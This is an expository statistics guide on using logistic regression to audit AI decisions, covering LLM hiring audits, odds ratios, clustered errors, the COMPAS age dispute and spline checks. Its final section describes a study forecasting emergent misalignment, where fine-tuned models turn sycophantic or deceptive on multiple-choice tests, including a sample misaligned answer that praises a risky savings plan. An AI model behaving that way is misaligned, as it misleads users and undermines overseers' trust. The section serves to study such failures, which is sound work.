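# Logistic and multinomial logistic regression for auditing the decisions of AI models

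## How regression is used to audit a model's decisions

Logistic regression is a statistical method for relating a yes-or-no outcome to the circumstances in which it occurred. Epidemiologists use it to relate a disease to an exposure, and economists use it to study who finds work. Researchers also use it to audit AI systems by finding out, from outside, which features of a case affect the system's decisions. Asking the system for its reasons is a poor substitute. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) compared the reasons that language models gave for recommending a hotel with the attributes that affected their choices. The two agreed only in part. A hotel's position in the list and its number of reviews affected the choices, but neither appeared in the stated reasons.

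In the data for such an audit, each row is one decision. One column holds the outcome, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the others hold the predictors, which are features of the case such as an applicant's experience or a hotel's price. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), for example, language models chose between two options described by four attributes, each at a low, medium or high level, and a logistic regression related the choice to the difference between the options on each attribute. The study treats the fitted equation as a reconstruction of how the choices vary with the attributes. It does not claim that the model computes anything similar, and the same caution applies to every audit of this type. When a decision has more than two possible outcomes, multinomial logistic regression extends the method with a set of coefficients for each outcome but one.

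### Randomised attributes and decisions already made

The meaning of a coefficient depends on where the data came from. In a randomised audit, the auditor writes the cases and controls the attribute of interest. For *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) built pairs of job applicants who were identical except for a distinctively Black or distinctively White name. They had 14 language models answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screen for each applicant, with 24,024 pairs per model. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered "yes" 2.12 percentage points more often for White names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names. Because only the name differs within a pair, the name must cause the gap.

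The same logic works with many attributes at once. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, crossed 10,800 invented freelancer profiles with 16 project briefs, so that each attribute varied independently of the others. A coefficient from such a design estimates the causal effect of an attribute on the decision, averaged over the mix of cases the auditor invented. Real applicants come in a different mix, and Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

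In an audit of decisions already made, attributes are correlated with one another. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes two errors that can result. If the women in a pool have more experience than the men and the auditor has no column for experience, the coefficient on gender includes the effect of experience. Controlling for every available column can also mislead. Suppose a lender's system rejects applicants from certain postcodes, postcode has no bearing on repayment, and one group mostly lives there. Controlling for postcode then removes the disparity from the group's coefficient, although an unjustified rule produced it. Jung and colleagues propose using all the columns to estimate how well each possible decision would serve the decision maker's stated objective, then comparing groups while controlling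 only for that estimate. The auditor then examines how sensitive the result is to unmeasured factors. This method requires a measurable objective. Without such a strategy, the coefficient is only an adjusted association.

Neither kind of audit replaces the other. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) explains that a controlled audit detects disparate treatment, meaning decisions that take race or gender itself into account, while an audit of real cases measures how groups fare given the real differences between them. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) did both in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, using 801 real applications for teaching jobs. In the original applications, the direction of the racial gap in GPT-3.5's ratings depended on the passing score they chose, and the estimates were imprecise. When they swapped names and pronouns at random,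 most of the eight models rated women and minority applicants moderately higher. Hiding names and pronouns barely changed the gaps in the original applications, though, and the rest of an application predicted race and gender fairly well. A model whose ratings don't change with names and pronouns can still disadvantage a group based on the rest of the application.

### Odds, log-odds and rates

Let p be the probability that the system says yes. A straight line is a bad model for p, because a line runs below 0 and above 1. Logistic regression draws the line for the log-odds (or logit), the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), which can take any value:

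log(p/(1−p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ

Each one-unit increase in x₁ adds β₁ to the log-odds, whatever the starting point, and so multiplies the odds by exp(β₁), which is called the odds ratio. Shalizi (2024), in *Logistic Regression*, stresses that nothing in mathematics or nature guarantees that the equation holds, so an analyst who assumes it has to check it.

Take a system that screens 200 candidates, 100 from each of two groups.

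| Group | Selected | Rejected | Selection rate | Odds of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 60/40 = 1.5 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 50/50 = 1.0 |

The odds ratio for B against A is 1.0/1.5 = 0.67, and its logarithm, −0.405, is the coefficient for membership of B in a logistic regression. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.50/0.60 = 0.83. New York City's Local Law 144 requires publication of the ratio of selection rates from audits of automated hiring tools, and under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths" rule, a ratio of 0.80 or lower is a warning sign. This system's ratio of 0.83 is above that threshold, but an auditor who mistook the odds ratio of 0.67 for the ratio of selection rates would flag the system.

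Odds ratios always lie further from 1 than the corresponding ratios of rates. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) gives an example in which one group's rate is 20% and the odds ratio is 2. The other group's rate is then 33.3%, not the 40% that doubling would give. The gap shrinks as the outcome gets rarer, and *Improved Risk Ratio Approximation by Complementary Log-Log Models* (2025) reports that analysts usually read an odds ratio as a ratio of rates when the outcome's rate is below 10%. AI systems' selection rates are often far above 10%.

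Odds ratios can also change when a predictor is added to the model, even without confounding, which can mislead people used to linear regression. Suppose half the candidates in each group apply for easy jobs and half for hard ones. For easy jobs, the system selects 90% of A and 75% of B; for hard jobs, it selects 25% and 10%. The odds ratio for B is 0.33 in both kinds of job. When the jobs are pooled, the selection rates are 57.5% and 42.5%, and the odds ratio is 0.55. Nothing confounds the comparison, and the gap in rates is 15 points throughout. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility, and *On Modeling and Estimation for the Relative Risk and Risk Difference* (2015) notes that it persists even when the attribute is randomised. According to *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024), adding a predictor that matters generally moves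 the group's odds ratio further from 1, because the new coefficient measures a different quantity. An auditor should therefore not treat a change in the odds ratio between two models with different predictors as evidence of confounding, and it helps to report differences in predicted rates alongside the odds ratio.

### How the computer finds the coefficients

The maximum likelihood estimate is the set of coefficient values under which the observed decisions are most probable. If the decisions are independent, their joint probability is a product, and its logarithm is a sum over all rows:

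ℓ(β) = Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1−yᵢ) log(1−pᵢ)]

Here yᵢ is the decision in row i, and pᵢ is the probability that the equation gives for it. Setting the slope of this log-likelihood to zero yields one condition for each predictor, Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢⱼ = 0. For a group indicator, this means that the fitted number of selections in the group must equal the actual number. In general no formula solves these conditions, so software climbs towards the maximum by Newton's method:

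new β = old β + (XᵀWX)⁻¹ Xᵀ(y − p)

X is the table of predictors with a column of ones for the intercept, and W is a diagonal matrix with the weights pᵢ(1−pᵢ). The last factor is the slope, and the matrix XᵀWX measures the curvature, so the steps are shorter where the surface bends more sharply. Rodríguez's *Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* shows the same step as a weighted linear regression. The computer forms a working outcome, zᵢ = (current log-odds) + (yᵢ − pᵢ)/(pᵢ(1−pᵢ)), regresses it on the predictors with weights pᵢ(1−pᵢ), updates the probabilities and repeats. The method is called iteratively reweighted least squares because the weights change each time the probabilities are updated.

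In the example, both coefficients start at zero, so every probability is 0.5. Group A has 60 selections, 10 more than the equation predicts, and the curvature for that group is 100 × 0.25 = 25. The first step moves A's log-odds to 10/25 = 0.4. Group B already fits. At 0.4, the predicted number for A is 59.87. The second step adds 0.0055, bringing the value within 0.00001 of the exact answer, log(1.5) = 0.40547. The software stops at convergence, when a further step changes almost nothing.

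### Standard errors and two tests

The curvature of the log-likelihood at its maximum also determines the precision of the estimates, because a sharper peak leaves a narrower range of plausible coefficients. XᵀWX at the final estimates is the information matrix, and its inverse gives the variances. In the example, the weights sum to 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24 for A and 25 for B, so the matrix has rows (49, 25) and (25, 25). The inverse's entry for the coefficient of B is 49/600 = 0.0817, and its square root, 0.286, is the standard error. For a two-by-two table, a quicker way to get the same standard error is to take the square root of 1/60 + 1/40 + 1/50 + 1/50.

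The 95% interval is −0.405 ± 1.96 × 0.286 on the log scale. Exponentiating the ends gives odds ratios from 0.38 to 1.17. So the 200 decisions are compatible both with no difference between the groups and with odds for B less than half of A's. With 1,000 candidates in each group and the same rates, the interval would run from 0.56 to 0.80.

A Wald test divides the coefficient by its standard error. In the example, this gives −0.405/0.286 = −1.42, with a p-value of 0.156. A likelihood-ratio test refits the model without the predictor and doubles the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods. In the example, this gives 2.02, with a p-value of 0.155 under a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

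The two tests give nearly the same result here because the log-likelihood is close to a parabola. The Wald test in effect assumes a parabola, using the curvature at the maximum to extrapolate to a coefficient of zero, while the likelihood-ratio test uses the actual log-likelihood at both points. With few decisions or very large coefficients, the two can disagree badly, and the likelihood-ratio test is then usually safer. It can also test several coefficients at once, such as all those for an applicant's country, with one degree of freedom for each coefficient dropped.

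### Groups and the reference category

A regression needs numbers, so the auditor codes group membership as dummy variables, columns that hold 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. Four groups need only three dummies, because with a fourth the columns would sum to the intercept's column of ones and the equations would have no unique solution. The group without a dummy is the reference category, and each dummy's coefficient compares one group with it. In *Once Upon a Team* (2026), an audit of language models that pick software developers, the reference categories are the United States for country and "he/him" for pronouns, so the odds ratio for another country compares its candidates with those from the United States.

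UCLA's *What is dummy coding?* shows that in linear regression, changing the reference group changes the coefficients but not the model's fit. The same is true of logistic regression. If B is the reference in the example above, the odds ratio for A is 1.5, the inverse of 0.67, and the p-value stays the same. With three or more groups, the choice of reference has more effect on what a reader sees, because the printed table compares each group only with the reference. If the reference group has few cases, every printed comparison is imprecise.

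### Decisions that are not independent

The log-likelihood is a plain sum over decisions only if the decisions are independent given the predictors. Audits of AI systems tend to break this assumption because it is easy to put the same case to a model more than once. Hoffmann and colleagues scored every pair of profile and brief three times and sensibly averaged the three scores, which varied in only 2.48% of pairs.

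Suppose the auditor in the example had run each candidate five times, the system's decision on each candidate had never changed, and all 1,000 rows had gone into the regression. The odds ratio would still be 0.67, but the ordinary standard error would fall from 0.286 to 0.128 and the interval would narrow to 0.52 to 0.86. The disparity would appear statistically significant only because each decision had been counted five times.

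A cluster-robust standard error allows decisions from the same source to be correlated, without changing the coefficient. To compute it, we sum the terms (yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ within each cluster, here each candidate, and measure how much these sums vary between clusters. This variation, multiplied on both sides by the inverse information matrix, replaces the ordinary variance. Errors that repeat within a cluster add up instead of counting as separate evidence, so in the example the standard error returns to exactly 0.286.

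Correcting for clustering can also narrow the interval when each cluster contains members of both groups, because whatever the members share cancels out of the comparison. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), clustering changed the widths of the intervals for rankings by between −87% and +114%, but no conclusion changed. Gao and colleagues, who used four pairs for each job posting and clustered by posting, also found that their conclusions were unaffected.

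They had 6,006 clusters. The method relies on having many, and with only a few dozen it tends to understate the uncertainty. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) studies decisions about 36 founder names, so it adds a wild cluster bootstrap. This randomly flips the signs of whole clusters' residuals 999 times to estimate how large an effect could appear by chance alone. The auditor also has to cluster by the right source of correlation, because clustering by candidate doesn't account for the correlation between candidates who share a job posting or a name.

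Audit data can violate the assumptions behind these formulas in other ways too. The relationship between a predictor and the log-odds may not be linear, as the model assumes it is. Two predictors may be so strongly correlated that the variance of both coefficients is inflated. A group may receive the same decision every time (a case of separation), so that no finite coefficient maximises the likelihood. The optimiser may stop before it reaches the maximum, and an outcome category may contain too few decisions to estimate the coefficients the auditor wants. In most of these cases, as with dependent rows, the software still prints a complete table of estimates and p-values.

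## COMPAS risk scores and the straight-line assumption

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an audit of COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Much of the research on algorithmic fairness grew out of this audit. In its regression, Black defendants were more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with similar records. Critics replied that the race effect might come from how the regression handled age. Their objection concerns linearity in the logit, the assumption that each one-unit increase in a numeric predictor shifts the log-odds by the same amount.

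### ProPublica's regression

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 and labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* uses 2013 and 2014 scores for 18,610 people, obtained from the sheriff of Broward County, Florida. ProPublica kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. The regression used 6,172 of these people, including 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants. The outcome was 1 for a medium or high score and 0 for a low one.

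| Predictor | Coefficient | Standard error | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (reference: white) | 0.477 | 0.069 | 1.61 |
| Hispanic (reference: white) | −0.428 | 0.128 | 0.65 |
| Under 25 (reference: 25 to 45) | 1.308 | 0.076 | 3.70 |
| Over 45 (reference: 25 to 45) | −1.356 | 0.099 | 0.26 |
| Each prior offence | 0.269 | 0.011 | 1.31 |
| Female | 0.221 | 0.080 | 1.25 |
| Misdemeanour charge (reference: felony) | −0.311 | 0.067 | 0.73 |
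| Reoffended within two years | 0.686 | 0.064 | 1.99 |
| Constant | −1.526 | 0.079 | |

The 95% interval for the Black–white odds ratio runs from 1.41 to 1.84. ProPublica reported the result as "45 percent more likely", which is a ratio of probabilities for one type of defendant. The model's constant describes a white man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, a felony charge and no later offence, whose probability of a medium or high score is 17.9%. For an otherwise identical Black man it is 25.9%, which is 1.45 times as high. If both men have five prior offences, the probabilities are 45.5% and 57.3%, so their ratio falls to 1.26, while the odds ratio stays at 1.61.

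The regression grouped defendants into three age bins, so it treated a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age. Responsibly's *Demo*, a Python version of ProPublica's calculations, lists each defendant's age among the data fields. Prior offences entered the regression as a count, so each additional offence multiplied the odds by 1.31, whether it was the first or the twenty-first. Five prior offences add 1.345 to the log-odds, slightly more than being under 25. The later dispute was about age, although the count of offences was the only term the regression treated as a straight line.

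ProPublica ran a similar regression on COMPAS's separate score for violent reoffending, using data on 4,020 defendants. The coefficient was 0.659 for Black defendants and 3.146 for defendants under 25. Age thus had a far larger effect than race in that model, so an error in the age term could distort the results more there.

These results describe one county's scores from more than a decade ago. Jails have continued to use COMPAS, and *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* evaluates it at one in New Mexico. But ProPublica's coefficients are not evidence of how COMPAS behaves now, there or anywhere else.

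### The objection about age

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to work out part of the COMPAS formula from the same Florida data. The developer's guide for practitioners gives the violence score as a weighted sum in which age and age at first arrest each have a negative weight. According to that equation, the score should fall along a straight line as age rises.

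To isolate the effect of age, consider defendants who had no criminal history and whose first arrest was the current one. They should have the lowest possible score for their age, so they form the lower edge of the points on a plot of raw score against age. That edge is curved, whereas it would be straight if the guide were right. For the general score, it falls by 0.056 points a year up to about age 33, by 0.033 from then to about 50, and by 0.021 after that. For the violence score, it falls by 0.205 points a year up to about age 22 and by 0.026 after 48. Random noise can't explain the curve, because a computer program produces the scores.

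The method requires the data to contain a lowest-risk person at most ages. Rudin and colleagues could check this for criminal history but not for the questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, which they didn't have. They also tested whether the edge could be curved just because young defendants are more numerous, since a larger group tends to have more extreme scores. The curve barely changed when they sampled at most 150 people of each age.

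A curved relationship with age can affect the race coefficient because Black defendants in the data were younger, with a median age of 27, compared with 33 for white defendants. A rule that flags exactly the defendants aged 24 or younger wrongly flags Black defendants at a rate about 10 percentage points higher than white defendants. If Black defendants are also younger within the 25-to-45 bin, the bin doesn't adjust for that difference, and the race coefficient includes its effect.

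This argument has often been misstated, partly because its first version contained an error. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018 preprint) objected that ProPublica "assumed linearity in age". The published article corrects this and objects instead to ProPublica's use of three broad age bins, which it calls a poor approximation, especially at younger ages. Both methods misrepresent a curve, a straight line by leaving out the bend and bins by leaving out any change within each bin.

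The age bins could plausibly explain some of the race coefficient of 0.477, but explaining all of it would take a large age gap between Black and white defendants within the same bin. ProPublica's figures allow a rough estimate of that gap. If the typical defendant was 22 in the youngest bin and 33 in the middle one (both ages are guesses), the difference of 1.308 between those bins works out to about 0.12 per year of age. To produce the whole race coefficient, Black defendants would have to be about four years younger than white defendants in the same bin. The median ages differ by six years overall, but the bins already account for part of that difference.

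A direct test would be to rerun the regression with a curve for age, but Rudin and colleagues did not do this. They acknowledged that a correct age term could reduce this problem, but thought it would miss their larger point that secret formulas make such mistakes more likely. They did rebuild the data from the raw records and repeat ProPublica's regression with the same three age bins. The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.521, slightly larger than the original. The coefficient for each prior offence fell from 0.269 to 0.155, so it depends heavily on how an analyst prepares the records.

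To test whether COMPAS depends on race, Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from the general score and tried to predict the remainder with four types of model, once with race and once without. The linear model's typical error was 0.573 without race and 0.562 with it, and the other three models also improved slightly with race included. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly after accounting for age and criminal history.

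A small change in prediction error is weak support for that conclusion. The squared error of the linear model fell by 0.573² − 0.562², or 0.0125. Adding an indicator for one of two groups lowers the squared error by at most a quarter of its squared coefficient, so a fall of this size implies a gap of at least 0.22 points between the groups on the raw score. The calculation is rough because the data contain more than two racial groups. On the curve Rudin and colleagues estimated, 0.22 points is the effect of a difference of about four years in age for a defendant under 33. They showed that ProPublica's age term was wrong, but not that correcting it removes the race coefficient.

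They also objected that the public data lack all 12 questionnaire items on work and education and all 10 on substance use. If the answers to these items differ by race, the race coefficient includes their effect, even if the model captures the effect of age perfectly.

### Replies and later reanalyses

Northpointe had attacked the regression soon after it appeared. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* lists "misspecified regression models" among several technical errors and calls the finding of racial bias false. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a 2016 rejoinder in the journal *Federal Probation*, also concluded that ProPublica's report used faulty statistics and failed to show racial bias. In ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, the reporters answered the charge of misspecification by explaining that their model was meant to test whether race was related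 to a high score after controlling for age, sex and criminal history, not to predict who would reoffend. A model with this purpose still needs the right shape for the effect of age.

In 2020, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza responded for the developer to the argument about age. They called the guide's equation a "clearly informal description" and said that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope (quoted in Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*). Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that the formula does transform age. The two sides nearly agreed that the age effect is curved, but each blamed the other for the confusion.

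The company also made two criticisms of the reconstruction. It pointed out that the models Rudin and colleagues ran "without age" still included age at first arrest, which is closely related to age. Rudin and colleagues replied that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and found none. The company's second criticism was that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. When they reran part of the analysis with arrests, the relationship between the score and criminal history became somewhat clearer, which weakens their earlier suggestion that COMPAS depends little on criminal history.

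Separately, Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted defendants by the date of their COMPAS screening and reported an important mistake in the samples that ProPublica had built to study reoffending within two years. The regression used two-year data for both its sample and one of its predictors, whether the defendant reoffended. That predictor is also odd because, as Rudin and colleagues point out, the score is calculated before anyone knows whether the defendant will reoffend.

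### How a wrong shape creates a group effect

The wrong shape can completely mislead an auditor, as an invented example shows. Suppose an AI system selects applicants by age alone, and the log-odds of selection are 2 at age 20 and 0 at ages 30 and 40. Half of group A are 20 and half are 40, while everyone in group B is 30. An auditor fits a straight line in age plus a term for membership of group A.

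| Group | Age | True log-odds | Selection rate | Fitted equation: 3 − 0.1 × age + 1 × (group A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2 | 88% | 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 |
| A | 40 | 0 | 50% | 3 − 4 + 1 = 0 |
| B | 30 | 0 | 50% | 3 − 3 + 0 = 0 |

The equation matches all three rates exactly, and its group coefficient is 1, which is an odds ratio of 2.72. The auditor would report that members of A have nearly three times the odds of being selected as members of B of the same age, even though the system ignores group.

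The two ages in group A determine the slope. Between 20 and 40 the log-odds fall by 2, or 0.1 a year, so the line passes through 1 at age 30. The actual value for B at that age is 0. Because the line can't bend, the group term absorbs the difference of 1. With 1,000 applicants at each age in A and 2,000 in B, the standard error would be 0.073 and the Wald statistic would be 1/0.073, or about 13.6. A larger sample would shrink the standard error without correcting the group term.

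No test of fit can detect the mistake, because the straight-line equation fits all three rates exactly. A line that falls by 0.2 a year until 30 and is flat afterwards, with no group term, also has three coefficients and fits the same rates exactly. The two equations have the same likelihood, although one implies a large group effect and the other implies none. An auditor who includes both the bend and the group term has four coefficients to estimate from three rates, so there is no unique solution.

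The auditor can settle the question only by comparing applicants of the same age in both groups. The first equation predicts that the system will select 73% of 20-year-olds from group B, but if the auditor submits some, the system selects 88%. Paired applications provide this overlap because they differ only in group. In an audit of past decisions, the auditor should check how each important numeric predictor is distributed in each group before fitting a model, and compare the groups only within the range they share.

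Age bins can also produce a false group effect. Suppose the log-odds fall by exactly 0.1 with each year of age, and in the bin from 25 to 45, everyone in one group is 30 and everyone in the other is 35. Both groups have the same age category in the model, so the 0.5 difference in their log-odds appears as an effect of group. This gives an odds ratio of 1.65, about the size of ProPublica's.

### Checking for a curve

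When the groups do overlap, the simplest way to check for curvature is to plot the data. The auditor sorts the decisions by the predictor, divides them into bins of similar size, and plots each bin's log-odds against its average predictor value. Adding 0.5 to both the number selected and the number rejected in each bin keeps the log-odds finite when a bin has only one kind of decision. If the assumption holds, the points should lie near a straight line.

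Suppose the system from the example decides on 100 applicants at each of the ages 20, 30 and 40, with both groups present at every age, and selects 88, 50 and 50 of them. The best-fitting straight line predicts 81, 64 and 43, so the plot would show the middle point well below the line. Smaller bends are hard to see, because with 100 decisions and a selection rate near one half, the standard error of a log-odds is 0.2. The plot also leaves out the other predictors, and one of those may be causing the bend. A plot is therefore a good way to see how the data depart from a straight line, but a poor way to decide whether the straight-line assumption is wrong.

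The Box–Tidwell test, named after the statisticians George Box and Paul Tidwell, adds the term x·ln x to a model that already contains x. The choice of term looks arbitrary, but it comes from asking whether some power of x would fit better than x itself. When the power λ is close to 1,

x^λ ≈ x + (λ − 1) x·ln x

If the true effect is βx^λ, the coefficient on the added term is about β(λ − 1), which is zero when the effect is a straight line (λ = 1). A coefficient clearly different from zero is evidence of a curve. Dividing it by the coefficient of x from the model without the added term gives a rough estimate of λ − 1. A λ near 0.5 suggests using the square root of x, and a λ near 0 suggests using its logarithm.

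The test uses a logarithm, which exists only for positive numbers, so an auditor testing a count that can be zero, such as prior offences, has to add a constant first. The constant is usually 1, and the result can depend on it. The test is designed to detect a single smooth bend, so it can miss a sudden step or a curve that bends one way and then back. It doesn't apply to dummy variables, because they have only two values and a straight line can always be drawn through two points.

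The test's main weakness is that its p-value depends on both the amount of curvature and the amount of data. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, applied the test to a logistic regression on 619,873 forecasts of world events. The extra term was significant for all four predictors, with p-values below 0.001 and absolute Wald z-values above 17. For a fixed curve, z grows with the square root of the number of rows, so a z-value of 17 would shrink to about 0.7 in a sample of 1,000 forecasts, and the test would not have detected the curvature. The data also included repeated forecasts by the same people, which Martin acknowledges and which probably inflated the z-values. Only the plots showed the shape of the curvature. For one predictor, the distance between a forecast and the consensus, the relationship was U-shaped, which a straight line cannot represent.

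The effect of sample size is easy to calculate in the three-age example because the Box–Tidwell test depends only on the log-odds at 20 minus twice the log-odds at 30 plus the log-odds at 40. This quantity is zero for a straight line. The table compares the sharp bend from the example with a nearly straight relationship. The last column gives the false group coefficient that each curve would cause if half of group A were again aged 20 and half aged 40, and everyone in group B were 30.

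| Log-odds at 20, 30 and 40 | Decisions, split equally by age | Expected z | False group coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 60 | 1.65 | 1.00 (odds ratio 2.72) |
| 0.10, 0, −0.06 | 600,000 | 3.65 | 0.02 (odds ratio 1.02) |

An auditor who relies on the p-value would trust the model in the first row and worry about the one in the second. In the first row, the test would miss the curve in about six samples out of ten, although the curve is strong enough to create a large false disparity. In the second row, the test would nearly always reject the straight line, although the best line is never off by more than about a third of a percentage point.

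A better approach is to let the predictor bend and see whether the group coefficient changes. The usual tool is a spline, a curve made of pieces that join at chosen values called knots. The simplest kind consists of straight pieces, and the age curve that Rudin and colleagues estimated for the general score is one of these. Written for a regression, it has three terms:

−0.056 × age + 0.023 × (years over 33) + 0.012 × (years over 50)

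"Years over 33" is zero for anyone younger. The second and third coefficients are changes in slope, so after 33 the slope is −0.056 + 0.023 = −0.033. If both changes are zero, the spline is a straight line, so a likelihood-ratio test with two degrees of freedom compares the two models. Many analysts prefer a restricted cubic spline, which joins smooth pieces and is straight beyond the outermost knots. With four knots, it needs two more coefficients than a line.

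For the 300 decisions above, a spline with one knot at 30 fits all three selection rates, and the likelihood-ratio statistic is 13.9 with one degree of freedom (p = 0.0002). Like Box–Tidwell, this test depends on sample size, so the auditor should also report the group coefficient from both the straight-line and spline models. If the coefficient moves from 0.50 to 0.48, the curve has little effect on the finding, however small its p-value. If it moves from 0.50 to 0.10, the straight-line assumption produced most of the disparity. The COMPAS dispute lacked this comparison, which should cover prior offences as well as age.

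Splines have drawbacks. The auditor chooses the knots and could try many positions until one gives a convenient group coefficient, so it is best to fix them before looking at the results. Where data are sparse, usually at the extremes, the curve can swing widely. The predictor also no longer has a single odds ratio, so the auditor has to report a plot or compare particular values, such as ages 20 and 40. To avoid this, an auditor may keep a straight line even after a test has rejected it, as the analysts deliberately did in an audit that forecasts misalignment. Others never test the straight-line assumption, as in an audit of language models that select software teams. Keeping the line is reasonable if the auditor wants only the average direction of an effect, but a claim about a group difference needs the comparison with a spline because the wrong shape can distort the estimated difference.

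## Forecasting misalignment with overlapping predictors

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller set of examples. Data with one narrow flaw, such as flattering business advice, sometimes makes the model misbehave in unrelated ways, and developers usually find out only by testing the finished model. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) used logistic regression to predict the problem before fine-tuning. They deliberately kept linear terms after a test had rejected linearity. Two of their four predictors are also nearly identical, a problem known as multicollinearity.

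### The outcome and the four signals

Each row of the data combines a model, a fine-tuning dataset and one of 16 failure modes, such as sycophancy or deception. Each failure mode has 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four answers, one of which is misaligned. In one sycophancy question, a user suggests putting all their savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned answer praises the plan. Each model answered every question 20 times before fine-tuning and 20 times after.

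The outcome is 1 if the rise in the frequency of misaligned answers was statistically significant across the 200 questions and exceeded a threshold based on how far the same model drifts after fine-tuning on harmless factual data. The outcome is therefore a measured change in a model's multiple-choice answers, not harm observed in use. The change can be small. Among positive cases outside the harmless datasets, 15% had a rise of less than one percentage point.

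The regression used 2,336 rows from 12 models and 20 datasets, and the outcome was 1 in 574 of them. It had four predictors:

- **Base rate:** how often this failure mode emerged across the training runs.
- **Coherence:** an AI reader's score for how consistently the dataset pushes a model towards this failure mode.
- **Spillover:** the dataset's highest coherence score across all the failure modes.
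- **Prior tendency:** how often the model chose the misaligned answers before fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues standardised the signals, so each coefficient gives the effect of a rise of one standard deviation.

| Signal | Coefficient | Odds ratio | Wald z | p-value | p-value, clustered by dataset | VIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.97 | 2.63 | 13.97 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 1.2 |
| Spillover | 2.81 | 16.7 | 7.14 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 16.0 |
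| Coherence | −0.79 | 0.45 | −2.73 | 0.006 | 0.031 | 16.0 |
| Prior tendency | −0.19 | 0.82 | −2.96 | 0.003 | 0.086 | 1.2 |

The high variance inflation factor (VIF) in the last column is a reason not to interpret the third row on its own. Taken alone, the row would mean that data pushing more consistently towards a failure roughly halves the odds of that failure.

### How overlap inflates the variance

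The VIF comes from linear regression. To isolate the effect of one predictor, the method uses only the part of it that the other predictors cannot account for. Regress predictor j on all the others, and let RSSⱼ be the sum of the squared residuals. *Centered and non-centered variance inflation factor* (2019) gives the variance of the coefficient as σ²/RSSⱼ, where σ² is the variance of the outcome's random error. If R²ⱼ is the share of the predictor's variation that the others explain, and TSSⱼ is its total sum of squares around its mean, then RSSⱼ = (1 − R²ⱼ) × TSSⱼ, and so

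variance of coefficient j = (σ²/TSSⱼ) × 1/(1 − R²ⱼ)

The first factor is the variance the coefficient would have if its predictor were uncorrelated with the others. The second is the VIF.

Coherence and spillover have a correlation of 0.97, because spillover is the maximum of a set of scores that includes coherence. The other signals explain about 94% of the variation in each, which gives a VIF of 1/(1 − 0.9375) = 16. The standard errors of their coefficients are therefore about four times as large as they would be without the overlap. The base rate and the prior tendency have VIFs of 1.2, so their standard errors are only about 10% larger.

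Correlation between the two signals makes their separate effects hard to estimate, but not their joint effect. If two standardised predictors have a correlation of 0.97, each coefficient has a standard error of 4.1, in units where the standard error for an uncorrelated predictor is 1. The sum of the two coefficients, which is the effect of raising both predictors together, has a standard error of 1.0, while their difference has one of 8.2. The joint effect is easy to estimate because many datasets have both signals high or both low, but few have one high and the other low, which is what estimating the separate effects requires.

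A categorical predictor has a VIF for each of its dummy variables, and these VIFs depend on which category is the reference. *Path Weights in Concentration Graphs* (2019) describes John Fox and Georges Monette's generalised VIF, which treats the dummies as one set. It is the determinant of the dummies' correlation matrix times the determinant of the other predictors' correlation matrix, divided by the determinant of the correlation matrix for all the predictors.

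### Why a coefficient turned negative

With two standardised predictors in a linear regression, the coefficient of the first is

(r₁ − r × r₂)/(1 − r²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the predictors' correlations with the outcome and r is their correlation with each other. The coefficient is negative whenever r₁ is smaller than r × r₂, even if both predictors go up with the outcome. Suppose the outcome has a correlation of 0.37 with coherence and 0.40 with spillover. With r = 0.97, the coefficients are −0.30 for coherence and 0.70 for spillover. If the 0.37 and the 0.40 changed places, so would the coefficients. Statisticians call a predictor in coherence's position a suppressor.

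The coherence coefficient is estimated with spillover held fixed, so it compares failure modes whose datasets have the same highest score. Among these, a lower coherence score only means that the failure mode is further below that maximum. Chen and colleagues rightly warn that the coefficient's negative sign does not mean coherent targeting lowers the risk.

They checked whether anything depended on the sign by refitting the regression without some of the signals and forecasting 426 new cases involving five stronger models and nine new datasets. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen negative one. Random forecasts would give an AUROC of 0.5.

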